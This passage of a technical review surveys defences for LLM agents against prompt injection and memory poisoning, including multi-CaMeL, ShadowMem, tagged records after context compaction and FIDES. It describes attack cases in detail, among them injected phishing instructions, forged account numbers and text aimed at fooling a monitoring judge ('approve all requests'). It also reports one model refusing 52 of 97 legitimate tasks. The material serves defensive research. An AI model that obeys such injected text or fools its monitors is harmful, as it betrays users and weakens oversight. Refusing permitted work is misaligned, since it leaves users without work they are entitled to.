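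Multi-CaMeL's guarantee follows from the structure of the calls. Each sub-agent call in the orchestrator's plan can be replaced with that sub-agent's plan, and so on down the tree. No planner has read a tool result, so this produces one plan for the whole system, determined by the user's request and other trusted information.

As with a single CaMeL agent, attackers can still influence which branch of that plan the system follows or supply harmful values. In one test, the program took the email address for a Slack invitation from the invited person's website, so anyone able to edit the page could choose who received the invitation. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without the policies on values, which could prevent this.

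Multi-CaMeL currently uses an extension of CaMeL's interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an email says "yes". The interpreter marks the variable as influenced by the email when the program changes it, but not when the program skips the change, although the unchanged value also reveals the email's answer. An unmarked value of this kind could enter Multi-CaMeL's instruction channel. The guarantee also covers only trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that message each other as equals, share a workspace or remember earlier calls.

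### Attacks stopped and work lost

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. They divided each suite's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The workspace suite, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. The split barely changed the difficulty of the legitimate tasks, and no model's score moved by more than about five points. Each attack success rate below covers 949 cases, and benign utility covers 97 tasks.

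| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: each agent protected alone | Attack success: multi-CaMeL | Benign utility: no defence | Benign utility: each agent protected alone | Benign utility: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
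| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected alone and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two differ by only about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every one involved boundary laundering. This matters because a failure in a multi-agent system does not by itself show that the interaction between agents caused it, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) caution in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works.

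The 0.2% is probably a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The benchmark uses fixed attack text that its designers wrote for single agents, but an attacker who knew about the boundary could write text aimed at the agent on the other side. We should be just as cautious about GPT-5.5's score of 0.0% with no defence, because adaptive attackers in large competitions have broken every frontier model tested.

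The multi-CaMeL repair lowered benign utility on this benchmark by about nine points on average compared with protecting each agent alone, and by 13 to 16 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks, so its utility scores need to be considered separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the environment with prompt-injection testing. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it scored 91.1% with no defence and 84.4% with either form of protection, so refusals may explain most of its apparent loss of utility. But those 45 tasks are not a random sample, so comparing the 84.4% with other models' scores is unreliable. A tendency to refuse could also make an agent look more secure than it is.

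The researchers measured utility again on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. They excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, mostly because the data did not exist, leaving 112. Protecting each agent alone lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the overall average by another 3.2 points.

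Individual models varied widely around these averages. Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by another 16 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rose by 6, which is probably noise given margins of error of eight or nine points. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models, but the evidence is mixed. With each agent protected alone, GPT-5.5 lost only about 5 points, but Claude Fable 5 lost 21, more than GPT-4.1 did.

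Planning in advance can also cause errors when an agent delegates work. A sub-agent that cannot find data for the requested dates or machine sometimes returns data for similar dates or a similar machine. An orchestrator that plans as it goes might notice the substitution, but one that has already written its program may carry on and report the wrong answer.

### Stored memory

A single agent that keeps notes can turn data into instructions in the same way. One session saves text from a web page in a note, and a later session loads that note as part of what the agent knows about its user.

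An agent can mistake text it read for a user's instruction even within one long session. Coding agents periodically replace a full conversation with a summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) planted a line, formatted to resemble a user message, in material the agent read. In five products that turn the conversation into plain text with speaker labels before summarising it, the summary recorded the line as the user's instruction 87% to 100% of the time. This never happened in four products that store the speaker in a separate field.

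*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a saved note affects an agent's later work. The researchers stored a preference for a risky version of a tool, cleared the conversation and then gave the agent an ordinary task. Across three models and two agent frameworks, the agent chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials. Notes that favoured skipping or reordering safety steps led it to do so in 53% to 69% of trials. With harmless notes or no notes, the agent never chose the risky tool or skipped or reordered safety steps.

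Those figures are close to a worst case. The agent's prompt told it to follow the user's stored preferences, and the harmful preference came in a direct request to save it. The experiment measures the effect of a note already in memory and doesn't test how easily a stranger could put it there. When the agent summarised the conversation before saving anything, success in steering tool choice fell to 61–64%, because the summary often omitted the preference.

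Multi-CaMeL's rule suggests that, for memory to be safe, a note should stay as untrusted as the text it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies this by giving each stored item an origin label that summarizing or paraphrasing cannot remove.

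## Shadow stacks: keeping a protected second record

An origin label is useful only if the text it describes cannot change it. Return addresses need similar protection, because a running program has to store them in memory that an attacker may be able to overwrite. A shadow stack keeps a second copy where the attacker cannot overwrite it.

### The call stack and its copy

When a program calls a function, the processor stores the return address, where it will resume afterwards, on the call stack. This region of memory grows with each call and shrinks with each return. It also holds the function's local variables, including any buffers for input, so a buffer overflow can overwrite the return address. The function then finishes normally, but the processor resumes at an address the attacker chose. Return-oriented programming chains together a series of these false returns.

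Control-flow integrity alone protects returns poorly. A function that a program calls from fifty places has fifty legitimate places to return to, and a graph of allowed paths has to permit them all. Burow, Zhang and Payer (2018) explain in *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks* that this is too imprecise to stop hijacking in general. The correct place to return to depends on which call just happened, so the program needs a record that it updates as it runs.

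The Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack* describes how recent processors do this. A call instruction writes the return address to both the normal stack and the shadow stack. When the function returns, the processor removes both copies and compares them. If $r$ is the working copy and $r'$ is the protected one, the return goes ahead only when

$$r = r'.$$

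If the return address on the ordinary stack doesn't match the copy on the shadow stack, the processor raises a fault, which usually ends the program. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that both Intel and AMD build this check into their hardware. Ordinary instructions cannot write to the shadow stack. *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux* (Tharwani, 2026) lists call and return instructions, plus a few special ones, as those that can.

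This copy is harder to protect than a control-flow graph because it changes with every call, so a system can't keep it in read-only memory as it can the graph. Earlier software designs often only hid the shadow stack at an address the attacker was unlikely to guess, which failed once an attacker could read memory and find the stack.

Some legitimate programs also break the pattern of matched calls and returns. For example, C's `longjmp` function abandons several calls at once and leaves their addresses on the shadow stack. The standard C library has to skip these entries, or the next return would cause a false alarm. A shadow stack also doesn't stop attacks that leave return addresses unchanged, such as changing a payment amount in memory.

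A shadow stack combines a record the attacker can't change with an exact check against that record, but the two can be separated. Burow and colleagues found that a program can skip the check and simply return to the protected address, which is faster and just as secure. So the protected copy provides the security, and the check mainly detects tampering with the unprotected copy. Skipping the check works only because the protected copy fully specifies where the program should go next, and few questions about an agent's behaviour have such a complete answer.

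### ShadowMem

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the shadow stack to defend against attacks that unfold over many steps. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a strategy document, then to look up a contact at another company, then to email the document to that contact. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they send a confidential plan to a potential competitor.

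Their system, ShadowMem, keeps a running summary of security-relevant facts beside the agent's own memory. Before each action, a memory manager updates the summary and a judge uses it to approve or reject the action:

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad (d_t, e_t) = J(a_t \mid m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is the summary at step $t$, and $s_{t-1}$ is the previous step, meaning the agent's last action, its result and any new message from the user. The manager $M$ combines the old summary with that step. The judge $J$ then receives the new summary and the pending action $a_t$, but not the conversation itself, and returns a decision $d_t$ and a written explanation $e_t$. In the published prompts, the manager also receives the pending action.

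In the example, ShadowMem approves the file search and the contact lookup. By the third step, the summary records that the document is marked confidential and that the recipient is a senior executive elsewhere, and the judge rejects the email.

The manager and the judge are the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different prompts. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on recorded agent sessions, with each action labeled harmful or not. The judge received a reward for each correct decision. In the tests of multi-step tool attacks, the manager also received some credit for later correct decisions, because a detail it discards may matter several steps later.

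### Results on multi-step tool attacks

In the first evaluation the user is the attacker, and splits a harmful goal into tool calls that each look innocent. The agent ran on GPT-5.1. Every defence in this table used Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Judge reading the whole conversation, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Judge reading the whole conversation, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% |
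| Judge and summary, untrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Judge and summary, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| ShadowMem (both trained) | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained judge with a summary stopped every attack by blocking everything. Most of the security came from training, which cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the judge without a summary from 62.5% to 16.7%. Adding a trained summary halved the remaining successful attacks and, perhaps more usefully, let more legitimate work through.

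These comparisons are based on very few tasks. Wang and colleagues started with 247 attacks and 88 benign tasks and trained on 206 and 70 of them, which leaves 41 attacks and 18 benign tasks for testing. But the attack success rates in the table are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably used only 24 attacks. If so, ShadowMem missed two and the trained judge without a summary missed four. A standard 95% confidence interval for two misses out of 24 is about 2% to 26%. The researchers got nearly the same results with 15 random seeds, but they used the same tasks each time, so the repetition does little to make up for the small sample.

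Attackers who knew the design did somewhat better. They could aim text at the manager ("update the user intent in your memory") or at the judge ("approve all requests"). Either approach alone left the attack success rate at 8.3%, and combining them raised it to 12.5%. The trained manager usually recorded such text as a warning sign.

A stronger attacker could read ShadowMem's internal messages after each rejection and used a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 to rewrite the attack. This attacker succeeded 16.7% of the time when it saw only the judge's explanations and 25.0% when it also saw the summary. One successful attack aimed to delete a confidential document. The rewritten request said that the file was an outdated export, that the approved copy was safe in another system, and that the colleagues on its sharing list had already moved to the new version. ShadowMem could not check these claims,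 and the summary recorded the deletion as routine cleanup.

### Results on persistent injection

In the second evaluation, the user is honest and the attacker controls what the agent reads. Wang and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking and Slack suites and five kinds of injection. The hardest, persistent injection, spreads the attack over several tool results. For example, a user asks the agent to read a web page, where the attacker has written that the agent must first find a permission token in a colleague's inbox. The attacker supports this with a message in the inbox that cites an invented company policy, then uses a false error message to tell the agent to fix the problem by sending a phishing link to someone called Alice.

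| Agent's model | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, ShadowMem | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, ShadowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.9% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Judging from the percentages, each model faced about 56 attacks, so a true success rate of a few percent could still produce these zeros. The training data also included persistent injections, and when the researchers left them out, the attack success rate was 5.7%. When they trained ShadowMem only on the Slack suite and tested it only on banking, the rate was 9.7%.

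Attackers who could read the internal messages still scored 0.0% here, compared with up to 25.0% in the first evaluation. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the user's request. An attacker who writes only tool results can't change that request, so the manager can always compare the injected text with what the user asked for. In a separate test that supports this explanation, removing the manager's instruction to track the user's intent raised the average attack success rate over the five injections from 0.7% to 7.5%.

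### How ShadowMem differs from a shadow stack

Wang and colleagues state two differences. A shadow stack enforces an exact condition, that two addresses are equal, whereas no formula can determine whether an action has malicious intent. The isolation is also only partial, because the agent's behaviour influences what the manager writes in the summary, even though the agent never writes to it directly.

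The second difference matters because a processor copies a return address without interpreting it, whereas the manager has to read the attacker's text to summarise it and can make mistakes. In the researchers' full record of the web-page example, the final summary attributes the page's false claim about permissions to the user. The judge still reached the right decision, but a summary with this kind of error is a poor basis for deciding what the user authorised.

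### Authorisation after compaction

Agents already depend on summaries like this whenever their software replaces a long conversation with one, a process known as context compaction.

Compacting an agent's conversation into a summary tends to lose restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which an agent rebuilds an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. The agent could reread its own files to recover its progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

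In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The summary omits that sentence, and when the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), an attacker can also make such omissions more likely by planting text that biases the summary against keeping a legitimate restriction.

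A summary can add authority as well as lose restrictions. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied Progent, which has a model write the agent's permissions from the user's request. They had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent then finished its second task in 41 of 60 cases, compared with only 7 of 60 when the policy was frozen at the first request. Progent looks for the request in the latest user message. But at all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A policy writer that took the request from that message would treat a model's summary as the user's own words.

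Suppose a user gives an agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number but gives the agent no instructions. The software then compacts the conversation into a summary, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. When GPT-5.5 wrote it, the policy allowed the payment in 189 of 320. When either model worked from the user's own messages, the policy never allowed that payment.

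Better summaries won't fix this. The models that wrote these summaries flagged injected instructions every time they kept the attacker's account number, because an ordinary notice has no reason to give orders to an assistant. They flagged the plain account number in only 30 of 319 cases. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit on any system that sees text without a record of who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that its policy accepts an account number from a genuine document, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

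$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A),$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the same total variation distance that Pant and colleagues use. If the forgery looks exactly like a genuine notice, the right-hand side is zero, and the system must accept both equally often.

Leaving account numbers out of the summary doesn't work either. Fei and colleagues tried a summarising prompt that did this, and 41% of the resulting banking policies still allowed the attacker's transfer. Without an account number, the policy writer often left the recipient unrestricted.

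### An exact record of the user's words

In their solution, the agent continues from the summary, while the policy writer receives the user's original messages word for word. This takes three steps, all in ordinary software.

First, when a message arrives from the user, the software attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. For message $i$ with text $x_i$, the tag is

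$$w_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{session}, i, \text{origin}, x_i).$$

The agent can't access the key $K$, so it can't produce a valid tag for a message the user never sent. At compaction, trusted code copies every tagged message unchanged and adds a second tag that covers the complete list in order. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate verifies all the tags and compares the number of messages with its own count. If every check passes, the gate releases the messages to the policy writer. Otherwise, it releases nothing, and the agent isn't allowed to call any tools.

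The checks stop different kinds of tampering. Tags on individual messages would stop forged messages but not genuine ones that an attacker replays later. The tag on the whole list prevents replays and changes of order. The count catches missing messages, such as one in which the user cancelled a payment. Deployers can also have the software tag results from tools they trust.

Fei and colleagues prove that, if an attacker can't reach the keys and counters, the policy writer receives either exactly the tagged messages or nothing, except with negligible probability. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but can't alter the record. They tested eight attacks on the gate, each in 76 conversations, and none got a false message through or hid a real one. Verification took less than half a millisecond per request.

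They also reran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions after compaction. When the summary replaced the user's request and there was no gate, 18 policies included the attacker's account, address or website, and 7 attacks succeeded. With the gate, no policy included any of these, and no attack succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. The gate didn't reduce useful work. When the software presented the summary as a tool result, the agent completed 19 tasks with the gate and 18 without it. It completed 27 without compaction, so the loss came mainly from the summary.

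### Where to keep the record

OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the model that reviews Codex's actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues edited a saved summary to say that the user wanted the next payment to go to the attacker. The earlier version of Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version in none.

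Inside a single running program, a filter of this kind gave the policy writer the same text as the gate. But when the record passed through a file the agent could write to, the researchers' version of the filter accepted old messages that an attacker had copied back in, while the gate refused them. This weakness is realistic, since Li and colleagues found that three coding agents accepted forged user messages from their saved sessions. If the software keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write, the tags become unnecessary. That arrangement is the closest to a hardware shadow stack.

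Even an exact record still has to be interpreted. Five or six of the 40 policies written through the gate would have allowed the attacker's transfer, because the user's own request left the recipient open. The gate also treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's words. If the user says "pay the account in the notice", the record preserves that instruction exactly but doesn't show whether the notice is genuine. Someone would have to authenticate the notice itself, for example with a digital signature from the landlord. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a working product.

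### Which part carries over

The protected record carries over to agents whenever ordinary software can write it without interpreting anything. Such software can copy the user's messages, log which approvals the user gave, and count how many times the agent has used a permission. But a record of what a conversation means for security has to be written by a model, and whoever supplies the conversation can influence what the model writes, even if nobody can edit the record afterwards.

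The exact test transfers less often because it needs a single correct value. In the rent example, that value is the account number the user gave, and software can compare it with the recipient of the payment as strictly as a processor compares two return addresses. No such value determines whether a strategy document should go to a business contact, so ShadowMem needs a judge. The summary seems to make that judge more accurate, but an attacker who can keep rewriting a request may eventually find a version the judge accepts.

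## Information-flow control: labels that travel with data

Software can record who wrote an email and who may read it, even if it can't judge what the email means. Information-flow control attaches this record to the data as a label, keeps it attached as the data moves, and checks it against a policy before the agent acts. FORGE uses a simple version of these labels when it marks events as tainted or private, and so does multi-CaMeL, whose interpreter records which values came from tools.

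### Denning's lattice

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. In her model, an ordering of the labels determines where data may go, and a rule sets the label for data that combines several sources.

The notation $\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2$ means that data with label $\ell_1$ may flow to a place with label $\ell_2$. In the simplest confidentiality scheme, public $\sqsubseteq$ secret, which lets public data enter a secret file but keeps secret data out of public files. For integrity, trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted, so a trusted figure may go into an untrusted document, but text from that document may not go anywhere that requires trusted data.

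Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels, written $\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2$, which is the least restrictive label at least as restrictive as both. For example, secret joined with public is secret, and trusted joined with untrusted is untrusted.

Labels can also list people, as in an example from Costa and colleagues. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another, and an agent combines the two in a report. A has no right to the second document and D has no right to the first, so only B and C may read the report. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two lists of readers, their join is the intersection:

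$$X \sqcup Y = X \cap Y.$$

An integrity label lists everyone who may have written the data, and these lists add up. If the same two groups could edit the two documents, any of the four people may have influenced the report. For lists of writers, the join is therefore the union:

$$X \sqcup Y = X \cup Y.$$

In practice, each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for who may have written it. When software combines data, it joins each kind of label separately. Only readers allowed to see every input may see the result, and the result's possible writers include those of every input. A summary that draws on a stranger's web page and a private memo is therefore both untrusted and secret.

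### An early system for agents

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) applies integrity labels to agents in a design called the f-secure system. A planning model writes one step at a time, ordinary code executes each step, and a security monitor withholds any untrusted result from the planner.

In one example, the user wants an email sent to the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. A search returns two messages from colleagues and one from an attacker. The monitor checks each message separately, so the planner receives the colleagues' figures ($724 and $1,024) but not the attacker's text. Labels also carry over when data is copied. When an agent appends an outside file to a trusted one, the merged file becomes untrusted, and the planner can't read it.

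On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, the basic attacks succeeded 17.4% to 51.6% of the time against ordinary agents based on four models of that period. None succeeded against the f-secure system. But the test labelled every tool output as untrusted, so the planner never received an attacker's text, and this result mainly confirms that the monitor worked. Costa and colleagues add that the implementation still let untrusted data influence plans indirectly. The design also did not handle well tasks in which the next step depends on an untrusted email.

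### FIDES step by step

In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a more flexible system that keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels everything that passes through it.

In the Project X task, the developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public. The agent then fetches the emails, and a wrapper around the mail tool labels the result. Each field can have its own label, so the body of an email may be untrusted while a timestamp from the mail server is trusted. The email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

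Next, the software sends the context to the model. FIDES can't tell which parts of the context influenced the model's output, so it gives the output the join of all the input labels:

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n.$$

This conservative rule causes restrictions to build up, a problem known as label creep. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate which inputs affected the output.

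If the output is a tool call, the software checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the policy, and runs the tool only if they comply. It then gives the result a label that covers the call, the arguments and all the data the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so an agent can't remove the label from a stranger's text by saving it to a file and reading it back.

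### Two policies

FIDES has one basic policy for consequential actions, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. The call may proceed only if the model produced it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted too. The other policy protects confidentiality. If $S$ is the set of people who may read some data and $R$ is the set of people who would receive it, a call may send the data only if

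$$R \subseteq S.$$

Either policy would stop the outsider's attack on the Project X task. The request to forward a private message comes from a context that contains a stranger's email, and the outsider isn't one of the message's permitted readers.

Used alone, the confidentiality policy doesn't prevent an attacker from taking over the agent, but it limits the damage because the agent can send data only to people already allowed to read it. The policy on consequential actions, by contrast, lets private data out, but only when the decision to release it came from a trusted context, which security researchers call robust declassification. A user can therefore deliberately ask the agent to send a private summary to an outside client, which FORGE's simple policy would have blocked.

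The policies that Costa and colleagues tested were looser than these definitions suggest. Emails and chat messages had to meet only one of the two conditions. An agent under an attacker's influence could still write to people cleared to read the content, as long as the message contained no untrusted link, which could carry data to an attacker's server. Payments, deletions and password changes required a trusted context, but the check did not cover the labels on their arguments, so the agent could decide on a payment in a trusted context and then take the account number from a hostile invoice. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule that also covers the account number, but the published results don't measure how much that rule would limit the agent.

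### The email task with and without variables

A basic planner, meaning an ordinary agent loop with labels added, can't complete the Project X task under a rule that requires a trusted context. Reading the emails makes its context untrusted, so the software blocks the email to the manager even if every message it read is harmless.

FIDES avoids the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context. It stores the text in variables and shows the planner only their names. In simplified form, the agent makes three calls:

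```
read_emails(subject="Project X")               → #emails
query_llm("Summarise these emails.", #emails)  → #summary
send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=#summary)
```

The second call goes to a quarantined model, as in CaMeL. The planner never reads the emails or the summary, so its context stays trusted and the last call is allowed. Just before running that call, the software replaces `#summary` with the actual text, which keeps its untrusted label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body.

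CaMeL writes all these calls in advance, but the FIDES planner chooses each step after the previous one finishes. FIDES hides a field only if the field's label would make the context more restrictive, so the planner can still use trusted fields such as dates and amounts. If the planner needs to read a hidden field, it can open the variable that holds it, but the context then takes on that variable's label.

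As with CaMeL, a hostile email could still make the quarantined model return a false or empty summary.

### What a yes or no can do

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner must check for a request, but reading the emails would make its context untrusted.

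FIDES can instead require the quarantined model's answer to fit an output schema, a format the planner sets in advance. Here the schema allows only true or false. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by preventing the model from choosing any token that would break it, so the answer can't contain an instruction. The planner reads the answer, and if it is true, another query extracts the meeting's details into a variable that goes directly to the calendar tool.

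The data's format becomes part of its label. An untrusted true-or-false value is less restricted than untrusted free text, and a policy may allow a consequential action to depend on the true-or-false value. Such a value carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight tasks carries at most three.

Limiting the quarantined model's answer to one bit restricts what an attacker can express, but even one bit can do serious harm, depending on what the planner does with it. In an AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model's yes or no decides whether the agent spends the user's money. A fake review that fools this model would produce a booking without giving the planner any instructions. This is the same branch steering that affects fixed plans.

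Repeated yes-or-no questions about a secret could also gradually reveal it, since ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so there is little evidence on how well these limits work in practice.

### Results on AgentDojo

With the policy checks off and GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

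That zero means that no attack violated the policy, although some attackers still got what they wanted. AgentDojo's own scoring counted a few successes, which Costa and colleagues examined by hand and excluded. In some, the software had blocked the harmful call. In others, the policy permitted the attacker's action, such as adding a calendar event with no participants, or the attack changed only what the agent said, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel.

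The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. Someone labelling a company's real data wouldn't have this advantage, because they wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would target.

The cost appears in benign utility, averaged here over the benchmark's four suites:

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
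|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks off, using variables reduced task completion by only 6.3 points with o1 (by the paper's calculation) but by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and used the quarantined model inconsistently.

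A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about how it compares with an unprotected agent. Full enforcement scored about 34 points lower than the unprotected agent with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

The results also varied by suite. FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel tasks with both models, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context and the variables only made the tasks harder. In the banking and Slack suites, more than 40% of tasks require the planner to act on what it finds in untrusted data, compared with 5% in the workspace suite. A typical banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment as intended.

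Some successes were lucky. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner flagged a transaction as suspicious because its trusted amount was large, then changed the password without reading any of the hidden descriptions. This complied with the policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as complete.

### Does FIDES rely on the model for enforcement?

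*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) states that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. If so, FIDES would have the same weakness as a defence written into a prompt.

The concern is attacks that look like ordinary collaboration. In one scenario, Emily wants her ex-husband Mark's diagnosis, which Jane's agent can read. She creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes, and the agent fills it in. In another version, she lists true and false medical details and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the remaining entries are the true ones. Attacks of this kind leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items when the model had detailed instructions to check identity and consent.

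The claim about FIDES is wrong, however. In Costa and colleagues' published algorithm, the planning loop receives the requested action, checks the action's labels against the policy, and stops the call if the check fails. Ordinary code does this, and the model can't skip the check or edit a label. The AgentDojo results support this reading, since successful attacks on FIDES fell from 21 to zero when the researchers turned on the checks. Shim and colleagues didn't include FIDES in their experiments.

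Emily's attacks might still work against FIDES, but the weakness would be in the policy. The tested policy allowed a message to reveal private data if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. If the system treated Emily's request as coming from its user, the policy could allow the agent's notes. A policy that always enforced the confidentiality rule would block the notes, because Emily isn't allowed to read Mark's diagnosis. The tested policy checked only integrity for deletions, so to stop the deletion attack, it would have to treat an edit to a shared page as a message to everyone who can read the page.

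FlowSeal, proposed by Shim and colleagues, relies on a model for one of its security decisions. Code intercepts every outgoing message, but when the agent has read private records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model decides whether the text reveals anything protected. Their confidentiality proof explicitly excludes this model's mistakes. In their tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of sensitive items.

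### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and later runs gave partly different results. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES with GPT-5 alongside Prudentia, a system they built on FIDES. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without human help, and how many it completed if a person approved every call that failed a policy check. No people took part, and the researchers assumed a user would approve the calls needed for a successful task.

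| Agent, with GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, handling variables no longer seems to reduce what the agent can do. FIDES completed more tasks than the agent without labels when approvals were available. Its lead over the basic planner without approvals was about 14 points, similar to the earlier result with o1.

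When Palumbo and colleagues enforced the FIDES policy through FORGE, benign utility with GPT-4o was only 33.2%, whereas FIDES itself completed 50.3% of tasks with GPT-4o in the tests by Kolluri and colleagues. The choice of agent helps explain the gap. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard agent, which puts tool results directly into the context, so the closest comparison from the Kolluri tests is a basic planner with labels, which completed 38.4%.

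Prudentia uses the same enforcement code as FIDES but gives the planner more information. The tool descriptions state which policy applies to each call, and the planner must explain why it needs to open a variable and what it will do next. This lets the planner avoid steps that would later block its own work. With the extra planning, Prudentia used about 22,400 input tokens and cost 3.9 cents per workspace task with GPT-4o, compared with 8,600 tokens and 1.7 cents for FIDES.

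### Endorsement and declassification

Much of Prudentia's advantage comes from handling exceptions better. Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged that strict information-flow control is impractical for a whole system. Useful systems, they noted, need authorised ways to relax it, such as endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted, and declassification, which releases secret data.

Prudentia lets the user endorse a document when the planner opens it. Suppose a to-do email like Alice's contains ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email keeps the context trusted, so the agent can complete the tasks after that one approval.

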